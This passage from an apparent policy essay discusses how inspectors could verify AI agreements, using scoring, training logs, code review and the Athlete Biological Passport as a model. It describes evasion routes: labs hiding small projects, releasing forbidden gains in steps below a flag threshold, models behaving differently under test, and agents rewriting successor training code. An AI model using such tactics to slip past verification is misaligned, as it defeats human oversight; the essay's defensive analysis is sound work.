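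A model that the lab never declares is a bigger problem, because inspectors have neither its scores nor its logs. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared computing is what a lab claims and checking that no undeclared computing exists. Almost everything inspectors can learn from models, code and logs concerns declared computing. But Scher notes that inspectors can compare a lab's records with its product releases, and a released model with no matching training job would show that the records were incomplete.

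Choussat and Khoja are optimistic about finding hidden projects. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could compare those companies' production and sales records with the computing that labs declare, then check satellite images and electricity use. This seems likely to work for large data centres, but it is much less likely to find the eight chips in an office that would be enough for about half of Barnett's innovations. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

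For small secret projects, the verifier would have to rely on people. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best, and cites as a model a US financial regulator's programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Baker and colleagues warn that the success of such programmes depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal they are. A secret project in which agents do nearly all the work might need only a few carefully chosen people.

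Logs can help a lab when its capability gain has an innocent cause. If better data produced the improvement, a dated experiment in which only the data changed would be an excellent defence. This gives an honest lab its own reason to keep detailed logs, especially since Anthropic struggled to explain its own jump in 2026 despite having far more access than any inspector.

Timing is the strongest argument for logs. A lab might use a new model internally for weeks before anyone tests it. By then someone could have stolen the weights, or the model could have rewritten the training code for its successor. A test would reveal the jump but couldn't undo the harm. Scher suggests giving inspectors access before deployment, but the lab can start using the model internally before they get it. Someone who reads logs as they arrive can still stop a run. Choussat and Khoja would also have inspectors limit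 how long agents work unattended and prevent agents from starting training runs on their own. If the main worry is a fast, irreversible step, these controls are worth having even if their likelihood ratios are poor.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Sport has used a similar inference since 2009. Some endurance athletes inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Direct tests often miss it. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) found that the better of two urine tests detected EPO in only 64% of samples from cyclists who were taking it. Detection worked best two to six days after an injection and fell rapidly outside that window. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore also uses the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood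 values over several years. Experts can look for the effects of doping in this record without finding the drug itself.

The passport's software starts with the normal range of values for the population. As samples accumulate, it gives more weight to the athlete's own history. It also allows for known influences such as sex, age, type of sport and altitude, according to the review *Athlete biological passport*. For each new sample, it predicts a range that should include 99% of the athlete's values if the athlete is neither doping nor ill.

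The version of WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2025) that applies from January 2027 requires an expert to review an athlete's file if a main blood value falls outside the predicted range. The expert, who doesn't know the athlete's identity, can call the file "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition". According to WADA's commentary, the opinion ultimately depends on the likelihood ratio between doping and the innocent explanations. The expert doesn't have to work out how or when the athlete doped.

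If the first expert's opinion is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing that opinion. If all three agree, they study the full documentation, write a joint report and consider the athlete's explanation. WADA's rules call for a charge only if they still agree. If they don't, the anti-doping body can order more tests or gather intelligence, and it can still use the passport in combination with other evidence. The statistical flag alone is not enough to convict an athlete, which is close to Scher's view of unexplained gains.

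*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, published in 2022, reports that the passport has helped identify more than 180 rule violations since 2009, and that anti-doping bodies also use it to choose whom to test directly.

### How often the passport is wrong

Heuberger and colleagues ran one of the few blinded trials. They injected trained cyclists with either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks and built passports for 47 of them. Two evaluators at an anti-doping laboratory then judged the passports without knowing who had received EPO. They detected 21 of the 23 EPO users (91.3%) and wrongly suspected at most one of the 24 cyclists on placebo, a specificity of 95.8% to 100%.

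With one false alarm, the likelihood ratio is about 22, far better than either ratio in the invented comparison. But the trial was so small that even zero false alarms among 24 people would be compatible with a true rate of just over 10%. Heuberger and colleagues also had to build their own version of the software because WADA's wasn't available to them.

A careful cheat can be much harder for the passport to catch. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) injected ten people with small doses of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, rose by 10%, about as much as it would after a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them while they were taking EPO. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a later review, points out that the study collected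 no samples after the injections stopped, when a drop in new red cells can reveal EPO use.

An AI lab could copy this approach by releasing a forbidden improvement in small steps. If a verifier ignores unexplained gains of up to 4 points, four releases with 3 unexplained points each would add 12 points without being flagged. A baseline that adapts to the lab's recent models would make this easier, because each gain would raise the baseline for the next release.

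The passport has a partial remedy. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* describes a second flag that checks the last two to five values together and is set so that normal variation triggers it at most one time in 1,000. A verifier could do the same and also keep one baseline fixed at the date the agreement began.

Frequent testing, by contrast, raises the risk of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 43 independent samples, a clean athlete has about a 35% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁴³). *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes a disputed case with 43 valid samples, in which two haemoglobin values fell outside the athlete's own range. One followed a legal blood donation, and the anti-doping side later dropped it from the case. The report also gives medical explanations for the other abnormal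 results. Most reviewers are less worried about such cases. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* calls the system "rather robust", although *Future opportunities* lists innocent influences among the system's main limitations.

### Where the comparison with sport fails

An adult athlete's blood values should stay within a fairly stable range, but an AI lab's models are supposed to improve unless the agreement requires a complete halt. A verifier therefore can't treat improvement over the lab's past models as abnormal, and has to predict how much the permitted inputs would add. Nobody can yet predict this with anything like the passport's precision, as the spread of estimates for algorithmic efficiency shows.

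There is also far less data on frontier models than on athletes' blood. Anti-doping researchers can recruit clean volunteers and give some of them EPO. Only a few labs build frontier models, each produces a few a year, and no one can run a comparable controlled trial on them. Blinding would be difficult too, because an expert who saw a model's size, training dates and scores could probably guess the lab. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which red blood cells don't do.

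Another difference is that AI could advance a lot during an inquiry. WADA says anti-doping bodies should be able to conclude cases within six months of notifying the athlete. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, so in six months the frontier could move to tasks nearly three times as long. In sport, athletes are provisionally suspended once the experts confirm their finding, and an AI agreement could similarly bar a lab from using or releasing a suspicious model until the inquiry ends. To be of much use, the ban would have to start earlier than in sport, perhaps as soon as a repeat test confirmed the jump.

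### An order of inquiry

The procedure does carry over from sport. A sensible inspection would start by testing the old and new models in the same harness, which exposes few of the lab's secrets. The inspector would then subtract the gain expected from the declared inputs from the measured gain. If little remained, most inspections could end there.

If a large gain remained, the next step would be to review the training code and compare the new weights with those of known stronger models. Either check might reveal an unlisted method or an undeclared parent model that explains the gain.

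The inspector searches the logs last because by then it is clear what to look for. Suppose a lab ran 10 million permitted jobs, and the AI reviewer wrongly flags one in every 1,000. Searching everything would produce 10,000 false flags. If the code review had traced the gain to one rewritten file that only 2,000 permitted jobs had touched, searching only the jobs that touched it would produce about two. These numbers are also invented, and the real number of jobs could be much larger. The narrow search could miss work done elsewhere and copied in, so the inspector should widen it if the file's history starts suspiciously late.

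The lab would have to keep and sign its logs from the beginning, since nobody can collect them afterwards. It would also need live controls on the most dangerous actions, such as an agent starting a large training run, without waiting for a test. A credible tip from an employee would justify checking the logs without running a test first.

Inspectors should also search a random sample of logs at labs whose models show no jump in capability. Otherwise a lab could do forbidden research as long as the research failed or was shelved. WADA allows expert reviews without a statistical flag, for instance after a tip, but it then sets a higher standard. The expert must find doping highly likely and an innocent explanation highly unlikely, whereas after a flag only one of those judgements has to be that strong. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that a lab with no unexplained gain would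 be accused only if its logs contained very clear evidence of forbidden research.
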